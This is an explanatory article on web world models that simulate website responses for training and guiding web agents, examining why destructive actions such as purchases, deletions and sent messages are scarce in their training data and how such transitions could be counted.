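# Missing destructive transitions in the training data of web world models

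## Web world models and destructive transitions

A web world model is a program, usually a language model, that predicts which page a website will show after a given action. Developers use it in place of the real site so that software agents can practise on its predicted pages, or consult them before acting, without touching a live server. Much of the training data for these models comes from crawlers and agents on live websites, and the people running these crawlers and agents commonly instruct them not to pay, delete, post, register or log in. The data therefore contains few examples of some of the actions where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

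### Pages, actions and transitions

A web agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that carries out tasks on websites, such as buying a lamp or clearing out an old folder, by clicking, typing and navigating one action at a time. Some agents look at screenshots, but many agents and simulators work with text, most often the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels. A checkout button is one line in this outline, with a role (button), a name ("Place order"), an identifier and sometimes a property such as "disabled". The agent acts by issuing a short command that refers to the identifier, such as a click on that button. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for its simulator because raw HTML is full of styling and scripts that are irrelevant to what an agent can do.

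A transition is one recorded step, consisting of the page before an action, the action, and the page after it. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions from one browsing session. Alibaba's Qwen team trained WebWorld on hundreds of thousands of trajectories, some of them 30 steps long.

Write *s* for a page, *a* for an action and *I* for the instruction that the model receives. WebWorld's prediction is then

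$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid I, h_t), \qquad h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t).$$

The model draws the next page at random from a probability distribution over possible pages. That distribution depends on the instruction and on every page and action so far, including the action just taken. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A single predicted page would not be enough, because two checkout pages that look identical can lead to different results. A good simulator should produce both confirmations and declined cards, in roughly the right proportions.

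Xiao and colleagues fit the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\log p_{n,1} + \log p_{n,2} + \dots + \log p_{n,T_n}\right),$$

where *N* is the number of recorded trajectories, *T*ₙ is the number of steps in the *n*th one, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave, at that step, to the page that really came next. For every recorded step, the training program computes this probability, then nudges the parameters to raise it. Suppose the recordings hold a hundred clicks on near-identical "Place order" buttons, 95 of which led to a confirmation and five to a declined card. The loss on those steps is lowest when the model gives the two outcomes 95% and 5%. Now suppose the recordings hold no such click at all. The sum then has no term for it, and whatever the model predicts at checkout comes from what it picked up elsewhere.

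Some simulators use less information. In the formula in *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the prediction depends only on the instruction, the current page and the action. Such a model has no access to a discount code that the agent typed two pages ago, unless the code still appears on the page. The *DynaWeb* model also describes what changes instead of writing the whole next page, since most of a page stays the same after a click. Chae, Kim and colleagues had already trained a simulator on similar descriptions in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024). Both formats are still in use. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) sorts existing simulators into those that predict changes in plain language and those that predict structured pages. The choice of format does little for the problem of missing destructive transitions, since the description "The file disappears from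 the list" can be as wrong as a full page with the file missing.

### Practice and lookahead

Developers use these simulators in two ways. One is to generate training data for agents. Xiao and colleagues let an agent pursue loosely worded goals inside WebWorld, then had a language model turn each session into a concrete task. The agent attempted each task, and the researchers kept only the successful attempts. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the resulting 8,000 synthetic trajectories raised its success rate from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated shops, forums and similar sites.

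Ding and colleagues use the simulator more directly, for reinforcement learning. The agent acts in predicted pages, a model judges at the end whether the agent completed the task, and training makes successful sequences of actions more likely. They mix in real expert trajectories to keep training stable. Newer work relies more on simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in its simulator matches or exceeds reinforcement learning in real environments. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) uses WebWorld's predicted pages unchanged to train an agent to resist prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent reads. The agent therefore also trains on any errors in those pages.

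The other use is looking ahead before acting. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe the loop:

1. The agent proposes several candidate actions.
2. The simulator predicts what each would lead to.
3. A second model scores each prediction as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).
4. The agent carries out the action with the best average score, looks at the real page that results, and starts again.

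With GPT-4o as the simulator, this raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that runs on real websites. Xiao and colleagues saw a smaller gain on MiniWob, a set of small web exercises, where their best lookahead setting raised the success rate from 64.3% to 67.5%. They concluded that simulators are more useful as a source of training data than for lookahead.

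### What makes a transition destructive

Most of what an agent does on a website is harmless. Opening a page leaves the site unchanged, apart from a new line in a log. Ticking a box on an unsubmitted form changes only the browser's copy of the page. Adding a lamp to the basket creates an entry in the server's database, but one more click takes the lamp out again.

A transition is destructive if its action has a lasting effect that is hard or impossible to undo. Examples include payments, permanent deletions, sent messages and many account changes.

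Other work on agents makes similar distinctions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sets apart actions that leave the outside world unchanged and divides the rest into three classes. An action *a* is reversible if some later action *a*⁻¹ restores the world exactly. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some further step leaves things in an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation is too burdensome. Compensable actions are awkward to classify as destructive or not, because the answer depends on how burdensome the repair is, which is a matter of degree. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of an erroneous notification followed by a cancellation message. The cancellation helps, but people may already have read the notification and acted on it.

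Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a stricter test with three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A refund that needs the shop's approval fails the second condition. A chat message that the sender deletes after a colleague has read it fails the third.

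Waghmare and Sufi also classify an action by what it does when it succeeds as requested. Under this convention, a click on "Place order" still counts as a destructive transition when the card is declined and no money moves. The convention is useful for simulators too, because they have to learn refusals as well as successes.

Some papers use "destructive" more broadly. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any action that modifies persistent state, including form submissions and browser cookies. Adding the lamp to the basket is destructive by this definition, though not by the narrower one. The broader definition suits their agent, which explores a site by going back to earlier pages, because any lasting change can make those pages unreachable or out of date. A plainer term for an action that alters data on the server, whether or not anyone can undo it, is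 "state-changing action".

### GET and POST requests

Network traffic gives a partial clue to which kind of action has taken place. Every request a browser sends to a server under HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has a method. GET requests a page or other resource, while POST sends data, such as the contents of a form, for the server to process. The HTTP standard, which Varnish's *rfc9110* reproduces, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the client does not ask for any change on the server. This classification is meant to let crawlers and programs that load pages in advance follow links without causing harm. The standard does not class POST as safe, and Dihan and colleagues treat it as a strong sign of a destructive action in their wide sense.

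The clue can be wrong in both directions, though. A site's programmers can make an ordinary link delete something. The standard warns about addresses that end in "page?do=delete" and requires the site's owner to block them for safe methods. But web server software cannot enforce this, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, so the application's programmers have to. Not all applications followed the rule. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) described how Google's Web Accelerator, which loaded links before the user clicked them, could in effect click every "delete this" link in a password-protected application, bypassing the pop-up that asked the user to confirm.

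Some GET requests still have milder side effects. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* quotes a Google employee as saying that when site owners complain about too much crawling, the URLs are often "add to cart" and "add to wishlist" links. Even a correctly implemented GET request can cost money, since advertisers are often charged when someone clicks their ad.

Many POST requests change nothing. Many sites send searches by POST because the query is too long to fit in a URL, and Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) note in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that an observer who does not know the site cannot readily tell such a search from a request that alters data. Their standard adds a QUERY method that marks such requests as read-only, but it helps only on sites that adopt it. Even a POST that does alter data may only save a draft. The HTTP method does not show whether the user can undo the change, which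 determines whether the transition is destructive.

### Two running examples

Two actions illustrate the definitions. In the first, an agent clicks "Place order" on a shop's checkout page, which shows one lamp, a delivery address and a saved card. In the second, it clicks "Delete" beside a contract in a list of files in an online storage service.

| Action | Plausible next page | Effect on the server |
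|---|---|---|
| "Place order" | Confirmation with an order number | An order exists and the shop charges the card |
| "Place order" | Checkout page again, with a message that the bank declined the card | No order |
| "Place order" | Notice that the lamp is out of stock | No order |
| "Delete" | Dialog that asks "Delete this file?" | Nothing yet |
| "Delete" | File list without the contract | The file is in the trash, or gone for good |
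| "Delete" | Message that the user may not delete this file | The file stays |

The page that follows checkout depends on the card's balance and the shop's stock, which the checkout page may not show. The best a simulator can do is assign sensible probabilities to the three possible next pages.

The file example is harder to classify because the effect of the click depends on the site's design. On a site that asks for confirmation, the first click on "Delete" only opens a dialog, and the click on "Confirm" is the destructive step. On a site that moves files to a trash folder, the click changes server data, but the user can restore the file. On a site with neither, one click permanently deletes the contract. The line in the accessibility tree may be the same in all three cases, so a model can learn how dropdown menus and search boxes work without learning what this click will do.

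### Why accuracy matters most for these actions

An agent can learn what a dropdown menu does by opening it on the real site with almost no risk, but it cannot learn what "Place order" does without risking a purchase. This is a large part of why researchers build simulators. Ding and colleagues list unintended purchases and account modifications among the dangers of training on the live web, and Xiao and colleagues say that avoiding such accidents is a benefit of WebWorld. The case for lookahead is similar. Gu and colleagues note that a single site such as Amazon has many irreversible actions, including submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings. An agent that explores by trial and backtracking has to reset the site after a wrong turn, which is possible in a sandbox but not on Amazon. Chae and colleagues motivate their simulator with an agent that keeps buying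 the same non-refundable flight ticket, a mistake that correctly predicting the lost money might prevent. A simulator that responds to every "Place order" with a confirmation is poorly suited to both uses, because an agent trained on it never encounters a declined card and an agent that consults it before acting gets no warning. Xiao and colleagues report a roughly similar bias in WebWorld, which generates "overly optimistic outcomes" that suit the agent's action, though they do not tie it to purchases or deletions in particular.

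## How collection on live sites leaves destructive actions out

WebWorld is a useful case because Xiao and colleagues describe every stage of their data collection and print the prompts they gave their agents. Their pipeline starts from a list of web addresses, sends a random crawler and then language-model agents to those sites, and filters the records they collect. Only one of these stages explicitly bans destructive actions. At the others, orders and deletions mostly drop out because the crawler has no account, the session is too short, or a filter discards the record as faulty.

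### Choosing the websites

Most of the addresses come from two collections of web text that other groups assembled for training language models. About 618,000 English addresses came from FineWeb and about 64,000 Chinese ones from CCI 3.0. Xiao and colleagues wanted the simulator to learn from the kinds of site its underlying language model had already been trained on. They also added lists of popular shops, social networks and news portals.

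A page ends up in a text collection if a program could open it without an account and found enough prose there to keep. Blog posts and product descriptions qualify, but a checkout page usually doesn't, because a visitor who opens its address with an empty basket is sent back to the shop. The list of files in a storage service is also left out, because anyone who isn't signed in sees a login form instead.

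Only 15.7% of the addresses led to a working site, and 85.2% of those sites passed a keyword filter against pornography, gambling, violence and similar content. A language model then scored the remaining sites on accessibility, content, interactivity and technical quality, and the team discarded those that scored below average. The interactivity score, at least, favours sites with something to click on.

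The crawler also follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the addresses that automated visitors should not access. Online shops commonly list their basket, checkout and account pages there, partly because such pages are useless in search results. A crawler that follows the file therefore skips the pages where purchases happen, even if nobody has programmed it to avoid purchases.

### Random crawls

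On each site, the crawler picks random actions from the accessibility tree, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or choosing from a dropdown, and stops after 3 to 10 steps. This produced 293,511 trajectories, the largest group of browsing sessions in the dataset. The description of the crawler mentions no forbidden actions, so it doesn't rule out clicks on "Place order" or "Delete".

The crawler would very rarely get the chance, though. Suppose that buying a lamp took only five correct clicks, and that every page on the way had 50 things to click on. The chance of making those five clicks in a row is 1 in 50⁵, or about 1 in 312 million. If a crawl had ten steps and every wrong click were harmless, there would be 252 ways to fit in the five right ones, which improves the odds to about 1 in 1.2 million. Even if all 293,511 crawls ran to ten steps, the expected number of purchases would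 be about 0.24. This ignores the name, address and valid card number that the shop would require.

A visitor without an account has nothing to delete, except perhaps an item in a shopping basket. A storage service, for example, shows the "Delete" button beside a contract only to its owner.

Other destructive actions are much easier to reach. The page where the crawler starts may have a contact form, comment box or newsletter sign-up, and a single submission can send a message that nobody can take back. WebWorld's crawler may well have sent some. But Xiao and colleagues did not use made-up identities for filling in forms, so many of its entries probably failed the site's checks on email addresses and phone numbers, and it would then have recorded an error message instead of a thank-you page. Form filling is also rare in the data, where typing into a field accounts for 5.12% of recorded actions,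 compared with 77.29% for clicks.

### Agents that set their own goals

The bans appear when language-model agents replace the random crawler. These agents set their own goals and explore a site for up to 30 steps, which is enough to complete checkout on many sites. Xiao and colleagues wrote four prompts for the agents, and the rules in them differ a lot.

| Prompt | Task for the agent | Forbidden |
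|---|---|---|
| Self-proposed task | Guess what a real user might want on this page, then do it | High-risk or privacy-sensitive operations, with payments as the example |
| Composite interaction | Carry out tasks that combine typing, selecting and clicking | Payments, real sensitive personal information and high-risk privacy actions |
| Curiosity discovery | Cover as much of the site as possible | Destructive actions in general; submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering, logging in and other sensitive actions |
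| Long-horizon dependency | Create sequences in which later pages depend on earlier inputs | Nothing |

The curiosity prompt is the strictest. It rules out both the lamp order and the deleted contract, along with many harmless actions. It's also hard to follow exactly, because it encourages agents to use the site's search box, and searching usually means submitting a form. The prompts for self-proposed tasks and composite interaction are less strict. Neither mentions deletion, so an agent has to decide for itself whether deleting something counts as high-risk.

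The prompt for long-horizon dependency contains no ban, and is the most likely of the four to bring an agent near a checkout. Xiao and colleagues wrote it to correct two weaknesses of simulators, forgetting the context and losing track of what the user has selected. They therefore direct agents towards actions that change the page, and rate filling in a three-step form as far more valuable than clicking on three news headlines. One of their examples is to choose size M, then blue, then "add to cart". However, they also tell agents to undo their latest action at a dead end, so that the data includes pages returning to an earlier state. This favours actions that can be undone. An agent can clear a filter or change a size, but a site may have no button for cancelling an order.

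These bans are only instructions to a language model. The published pipeline includes no technical block to stop a forbidden request before it reaches the site, so the bans work only if the agent recognizes forbidden actions and avoids them. It is unclear how much of the data came from agents with no ban, because the paper's data table groups the 38,356 sessions by the source of the web address, not by prompt.

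### Task runs, of which only the successful remain

In the last stage of collection, a language model looks at a website and proposes tasks a user could do there. Xiao and colleagues give the example "book a flight". The model then writes variants of each task with different details and wordings, and agents carry them out.

On a live airline site, this task conflicts with the payment bans in the other prompts. An agent without a card can fill in the dates and passengers and get as far as the payment page. If a judge counts that as a failure, the whole run disappears, because Xiao and colleagues keep only successful runs. If the judge is lenient, the run stays but ends before the payment. The simulator sees no confirmation page either way, and it certainly sees no declined card, since a run that ended with one would have failed. (What this selection does to a simulator's predictions is a separate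 statistical problem.)

These agents may not have visited live airline sites. The text describes them as working on "the corresponding websites", but the data table lists the source of these 94,001 runs as synthetic benchmarks and marks them as not real-world data. In a sandbox, an agent could complete a booking safely. But another prompt in the same appendix suggests that "booking" may not include a purchase. That prompt is for a later step, in which the finished simulator generates practice tasks. In its example, a request to book a flight from New York to London becomes a task of filling in the flight form and checking the search results.

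### Filters after the fact

Xiao and colleagues then clean the recorded sessions with fixed rules instead of a language model judge, because the judge's preferences would leak into the data. They remove unsafe content by keyword. They also cut every step that leaves the page visibly unchanged, reasoning that the usual causes are a slow connection or a page that failed to load.

For a click on a news headline this is sensible. Near a destructive action, an unchanged page can be a correct record of what happened:

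- The "Place order" button was disabled because the agent had not accepted the terms.
- The browser refused to send the form and showed its own small pop-up about a missing postcode, which is not part of the page's text.
- The server deleted the file, but the list on the screen did not refresh.

The rule removes all of these along with the failed page loads.

Sessions with more than 30 turns or 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are also excluded. If a shop's pages take 3,000 tokens each, ten of them reach the limit, and an order comes at the end of a session, after the search results, product pages and delivery forms. The training program has a lower limit of 20,000 tokens. If it cuts off longer sessions at that point, as settings of this kind usually do, it removes their last pages.

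### Reading the data table

Xiao and colleagues describe WebWorld as trained on more than a million real-world trajectories. They attribute 43.3% of the data to random crawls, 20.4% to agents with their own goals and 16.1% to task runs. These percentages match the file sizes in the data table rather than shares of the trajectories.

| Kind of data | Items | Share of items | Share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
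| Random crawls | 293,511 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Agents with their own goals | 38,356 | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Task runs | 94,001 | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Agent sessions published by other groups | 37,568 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Data in other page formats | 47,855 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Chat, question answering and page descriptions | 547,758 | 51.7% | 11.0% |

File size is a somewhat useful measure, because long sessions contain more text to predict and so count for more in training. But it is a poor guide to the number of sessions. Applying the 43.3% to 1.06 million trajectories gives about 459,000 random crawls, more than 50% above the actual number. File size also gives great weight to the Chinese crawls, which make up a fifth of the random crawls by number but four fifths by size.

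About half of the items in WebWorld are not browsing sessions. Xiao and colleagues mixed in ordinary chat so that the model would not lose its ability to hold a conversation, and rewrote general questions and answers as prediction exercises. None of this can show what a shop's server does after a click on "Place order". The team's own crawlers and agents recorded 331,867 sessions on real sites, or 31% of the total. Anyone who estimates the number of real purchases or deletions in WebWorld from the headline million therefore starts from a figure about three times too high.

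### Microsoft's stop rule

Microsoft's Fara models are web agents, not simulators, but they are trained on the same kind of recordings. Microsoft has been unusually open about what these recordings leave out.

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, describe FaraGen, a system that proposes tasks for live websites, has agents attempt them and keeps the attempts that pass its checks. The selection starts with the tasks, which must be achievable without logging in or getting around a paywall. One agent then operates the browser while another supervises. After each action the supervisor fills in a short status report, and one of its fields records whether the run has reached a critical point, meaning a binding transaction or agreement for which a user would have to give permission. Three kinds of action count:

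- using personal or sensitive information, such as a name or card number, to complete a transaction
- communicating as a person would, for example by sending an email or applying for a job
- doing something that is difficult to reverse

A positive answer overrides every other signal, including the supervisor's judgment that the task is unfinished. The system then disables all actions except stopping, so that the browsing agent has to work out why it must stop and the model trained on the recording learns that reasoning too. A recording of a flight booking, for example, ends once the agent has found the flight and before it buys anything. Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves them with "no training data of behaviors beyond these points", and warn that the model may behave unexpectedly there.

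FaraGen includes a simulated user, a language model that can supply approval or personal details so that a run can resume from a critical point. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no run ever crosses a critical point.

Even without the stop rule, there would be few recordings of purchases. In the table below, "verified" means the automated checks accepted the run as a success.

| Type of task | Runs verified | Average actions in a successful run | Runs used in training |
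|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring sites from the ClueWeb22 collection | 43% | 5.1 | 80,800 |
| Buying one item | 9% | 10.2 | 3,600 |
| Flights | 3% | 21.3 | 1,700 |
| Restaurant reservations and orders | 31% | 23.0 | 4,400 |

Runs fail partly because shops and airlines block automated browsers. With Browserbase, which hosts browser sessions and reduces such blocking, the success rate rose to 35% for single purchases and 11% for flights, but these runs added only a few thousand recordings. About 70% of the 145,000 trajectories in the full training set come from open-ended exploration, mostly in sessions of five or six actions.

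### A gate for live runs

The successor system handles live sites differently. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, use a single agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may not take irreversible actions on the live web, such as creating accounts or posting on forums. This agent can put questions to a simulated user. A cooperative simulated user is a risk on a real website, because it might say yes to a real checkout. So whenever the agent asks something, another language model, the gate, first compares the question with a list of forbidden side effects:

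- registering an account or logging in for real
- real checkouts and the final steps of a booking
- real messages and public posts
- changes to subscriptions or other real data
- personal information that establishes someone's identity

The simulated user may answer only harmless questions, such as those about filters, sorting and preferences. If the agent asks about anything on the list, the system stops the run and discards it.

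A simulator would lose more when the gate discards a run than it did under the old stop rule. A FaraGen run that stopped at the checkout could still supply the pages leading up to it, including a filled-in order form. The gate removes those pages along with the rest of the run.

The gate also checks only what the agent asks. Some users give permission in advance by ending a request with "Submit it", so the agent has no reason to ask. A later check rejects only runs that crossed a critical point without approval, which leaves just the instruction against irreversible actions to prevent the submission. The prompt that generates follow-up tasks is also inconsistent. It allows adding items to the cart and excludes irreversible actions such as purchases, yet one of its examples of a good follow-up request is "purchase it". WebWorld's "book a flight" is a similar slip. Prompt writers seem to find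 it hard to think of realistic shopping tasks that stop before a purchase.

Looking back at FaraGen, Awadallah and colleagues write that an agent trained this way never observes what a successful login looks like, "how purchases are confirmed, or how messages get sent". On Microsoft's web page about the *Fara1.5* models, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues use internships as an example. An agent can look up current openings on the live web, but it can't apply for one because that would need a real login and the application could not be withdrawn. Microsoft built sandboxed replicas for such tasks.

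### Restrictions in the goal, and in the wording of buttons

Another way to keep agents from doing harm is to write the restriction into the task. In a set of browser recordings made in June 2026 for training simulators, one goal asks the agent to find JetBlue's guidance on changing a trip "without completing any purchase or entering personal data". Another asks for a round-trip flight search that ends at the list of results. The recordings do include other kinds of failure. One session on an economics site consists of eleven clicks on the same "403 Access Denied" page. A simulator trained on these recordings would therefore get many examples of a site blocking the agent, but none of a bank declining a card.

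Researchers outside AI also avoid destructive actions on live sites. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, crawled 10,000 popular websites to test whether servers accept POST requests rewritten as GET requests. Although they had a direct interest in requests that change data, their crawler never logged in, and it skipped file uploads and any button or form whose wording matched a list of potentially destructive or state-changing actions. They also discarded recorded requests with such words in the address, so they never resent those requests as GET requests.

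The crawler still captured 21,280 POST requests on 3,200 sites. In a rough automatic classification, 24.0% of these requests were for searching or filtering and 16.1% were for analytics or tracking. Golinelli and colleagues call their count a lower bound on the number of POST requests their method could have reached.

A word list is simpler to run and easier to check than an agent's judgement, but it misses a trash-can icon without a label and may block a harmless "Delete filter" button. Training data from a crawl filtered this way would include few clicks on buttons whose labels indicate a lasting effect.

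### Reasons for restraint

This caution is justified because actions on live sites affect real people. When a crawler orders a lamp, somebody at the shop has to pack it. A fake restaurant booking keeps a table empty, and a fake job application wastes an employer's time. If 1% of WebWorld's random crawls had each sent one fake enquiry, about 2,900 people who never agreed to take part in the research would have had a message to deal with.

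Collecting destructive actions on live sites also carries legal risk. Awadallah and colleagues cite legal exposure and changes to other people's data as reasons for their gate, and note that some sites have policies limiting what bots may do. Ordering unwanted goods under an invented name could breach the shop's terms and perhaps raise questions of fraud. Awadallah and colleagues also consider logging in unsafe without supervision, especially for agents whose training is incomplete. Pages behind a login contain a lot of private information about the account's owner and everyone who writes to them. Xiao and colleagues did not automatically remove personal information from their data, which came entirely from public pages. Skipping that step for data from people's mailboxes would be much harder to defend.

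Making real purchases would also raise the cost of collection. A verified FaraGen trajectory costs about $1. If each one included buying a $40 lamp, 10,000 trajectories would cost about $410,000 instead of $10,000, and recovering the extra money would require 10,000 returns.

These objections are strong for purchases, bookings and messages to strangers, but much weaker for actions that affect only the researchers' own data. Deleting a test file from one's own storage account costs nothing and harms nobody, although the provider's terms may still forbid automated use. The curiosity prompt in WebWorld excludes all deletions, including this kind. That is a reasonable precaution with an agent that might not be able to tell a test file from somebody's contract, but it also excludes examples that researchers could collect at little risk.

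## How many destructive transitions existing datasets contain

Researchers who publish browsing data usually report how many websites, sessions and clicks it contains, but not how many purchases, deletions or sent messages. The closest thing to such a count comes from mobile apps, where annotators judged that about 2% of the recordings in one dataset and 8% in another showed an action a user would at least want to confirm first. Those figures don't apply directly to web simulators, but web data could be counted in a similar way.

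### Finding destructive actions in a recording

Searching the task descriptions for words like "buy" and "delete" would be the quickest method, but it would greatly overcount purchases. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of sessions on live websites, including one where the task was to buy a Wi-Fi router on Amazon. An automatic judge marked that session as a success because the agent had clicked "Buy Now", which only starts the checkout. The agent had been told to stop at login prompts and payment requests, so the session almost certainly contains no purchase.

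It works better to look at the actions themselves. Dihan and colleagues wrote two checks for their web agent, WebOperator. The label check runs before the action and uses only what is on the page:

1. If the user is not signed in, every action counts as safe.
2. A click on anything other than a button counts as safe.
3. A click on a button also counts as safe if the button is disabled, opens a pop-up, or has a label that suggests navigation or a temporary effect, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export".
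4. A click on any other button counts as potentially destructive.
5. Typing counts as potentially destructive if the agent then presses Enter, because this often submits a form.
6. Everything else, such as scrolling, counts as safe.

The traffic check runs after the action and classifies it by the requests the browser sent. The action counts as harmless if the browser sent only GET requests, and as destructive if it sent a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request.

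If a signed-in customer clicks "Place order", the label check flags the click because the button is active and its label contains no harmless word. The traffic check then confirms the flag if the browser sends the order by POST, even if the bank declines the card.

In WebArena, the traffic check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the label check had flagged. This figure shows how often the two checks agree, not how often either is right, and it leaves out any destructive actions that the label check missed. Both checks can fail on quite ordinary websites:

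- **A search sent by POST.** If the agent types a query and presses Enter, the label check flags the action and the traffic check confirms it, although nothing has changed.
- **A deletion behind a plain link.** The label check ignores links. The traffic check catches the deletion if the link runs a script that sends a POST request, but not if the link sends an ordinary GET request.
- **Background analytics.** Many pages report what visitors do by POST. If such a report goes out just after the agent opens a menu, the traffic check can mistake the menu click for a destructive action.

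There could be many false alarms. Searches, filters and analytics made up about 40% of the POST requests that Golinelli and colleagues captured, although their crawl avoided destructive buttons.

The rule about signing in is the biggest problem with applying the label check to data from live sites. Because of this rule, the check would find no destructive actions in WebWorld's random crawls, even if the crawler had submitted hundreds of contact forms. The check would be better suited to counting destructive actions without it.

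The traffic check is also impossible without a record of the traffic. Pahuja and colleagues list screenshots, HTML, accessibility trees and actions among the data they save, but no network requests. For a dataset like this, the best substitute is the page that loads after the action. An order number there is good evidence of a purchase, and a missing row in a file list suggests a deletion.

Somebody then has to read a sample of the recordings, including steps that the label check did not flag. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 transitions and the label check flags 2,000. If 37% of these turn out to be real, that makes 740. Now suppose a reader goes through 500 of the other 98,000 and finds nothing. The true share *p* among them could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample of *n* steps would have only a 5% chance:

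$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With *n* = 500, the limit is 0.6%, or nearly 590 missed actions, almost as many as the check found. Lowering the limit below 100 actions would take a sample of about 2,900 steps with no missed actions. One person could check that many steps in a few days, which is much less work than collecting the data.

The result would still be a count of state-changing actions. To find the destructive ones, a reader also has to judge whether the user could undo each change, and people often disagree about that.

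### A count from mobile apps

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) classifies the effects of an agent's actions when it operates a phone. The researchers drafted the classification and revised it in four workshops with 12 experts. The final version has ten general categories, divided into 35 specific ones.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| User intent | Buying an item, sending a message or changing a setting |
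| Impact on the interface | The "Submit" button switches off after the user submits a form |
| Impact on the user | A purchase reduces the user's balance |
| Impact on other users | The user shares a contact's details without consent |
| Reversibility | The user can retract a message for two minutes |
| Effects of undoing | Cancelling an order triggers confirmation emails |
| Effect of repetition | Pressing "Save" twice does not create a duplicate |
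| Dependence on circumstances | A bank login from abroad triggers extra checks |
| Ease of verification | The app may not show whether the garden watering really stopped |
| Time scale | A screenshot of a password creates a risk later |

The biggest change from the workshops was to the treatment of reversibility. The draft had three levels: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. The experts added a level for actions that users can undo only within a time limit, and another for actions that become harder to undo as a process moves on. Ordering a lamp is an example of the second added level, since the customer can cancel before the lamp ships but has to return it afterwards.

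Zhang and colleagues suspected that existing datasets contained mostly harmless browsing, so they collected their own data. They gave 15 participants a simulated iPhone, test accounts and a selection from 97 common apps. The participants looked for actions they would not want an AI agent to carry out on its own, then recorded themselves doing them. This produced 250 traces, each a series of screens leading through one task.

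A team of 16 annotators labelled these traces along with random samples from MoTIF and AndroidControl, two datasets of tasks in mobile apps. They also rated each task's impact. "Minimal" meant that an agent could go ahead without asking, "moderate" that the annotator would want to confirm the action or see a summary first, and "significant" that the annotator would want to do it in person. The results below exclude incomplete traces, which the team removed.

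| Dataset | Traces rated | Moderate or significant impact | Browsing and searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoTIF | 484 | 1.86% | 73.0% |
| AndroidControl | 744 | 7.80% | 61.8% |
| Recorded by participants | 209 | 73.2% | 21.5% |

The 1.86% share in MoTIF comes from only nine traces, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%. For AndroidControl, the range is about 6% to 10%. When participants were asked to record risky actions, 49.3% of their traces had moderate impact and 23.9% had significant impact, but more than a quarter still had minimal impact. These shares don't measure how common risky actions are in everyday use.

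The comparison supports the suspicion that ordinary datasets contain few consequential actions, but it is only a rough guide to how many destructive transitions a simulator would be trained on. The ratings apply to whole traces, and most steps in a trace are harmless taps leading up to the consequential one. The participants' traces average 5.3 screens, or about four transitions. If each consequential trace has one consequential step, only about one transition in six is consequential even in this unusually risky collection. The proportion in MoTIF would be well below 1% if its traces are of similar length.

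The ratings also measure whether people want to be asked about an action, not whether they can undo it. Reversibility has its own label, but the first two annotators agreed on it only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the overall impact rating. A count of irreversible actions would therefore depend heavily on who labelled them, or at least on how precisely the instructions defined "irreversible".

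Language models could label far more data than 16 people can, but those in the study were not accurate enough. The best, GPT-4 with screenshots, matched the human impact rating on 58% of the participants' traces. It tended to overestimate harm, and in one case rated clearing the history of an empty calculator as significant. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better, but they would still need to be checked against reliable human labels, and the human labels for reversibility are weak.

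### What the training data for web simulators could contain

The table covers datasets used to train web simulators, plus Explorer, which was used to train agents. Their main descriptions do not report a count of destructive actions, but the way each dataset was collected at least shows which ones it could contain.

| Data | Size | Sites | Signed in | Stated restrictions | Could destructive actions occur? |
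|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues, live part | 5,577 demonstrations | 15 live sites | No | No logins or content submission | Only if the agent broke the rules |
| Murty and colleagues, sandbox part | 4,695 demonstrations | 5 WebArena sites | Not stated | None | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues, random exploration | 3,160,247 interactions | 1,247,960 live addresses | Not stated | None, but "potentially harmful data" removed | By chance |
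| Gu and colleagues, sandbox part | 25,000 interactions per site | 3 VisualWebArena sites | Not stated | None | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Successful runs on 1,516 tasks | Live sites | Unclear | None in the method description | Possibly |
| Pahuja and colleagues | 94,000 successful trajectories | 49,000 live addresses | No | Stop at logins and payment requests | Messages and form submissions, but not payments |

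The datasets' sizes are hard to compare because the units differ. The trajectories that Pahuja and colleagues kept average 7.7 steps, for a total of about 720,000 transitions. The two parts of the first dataset total roughly 100,000.

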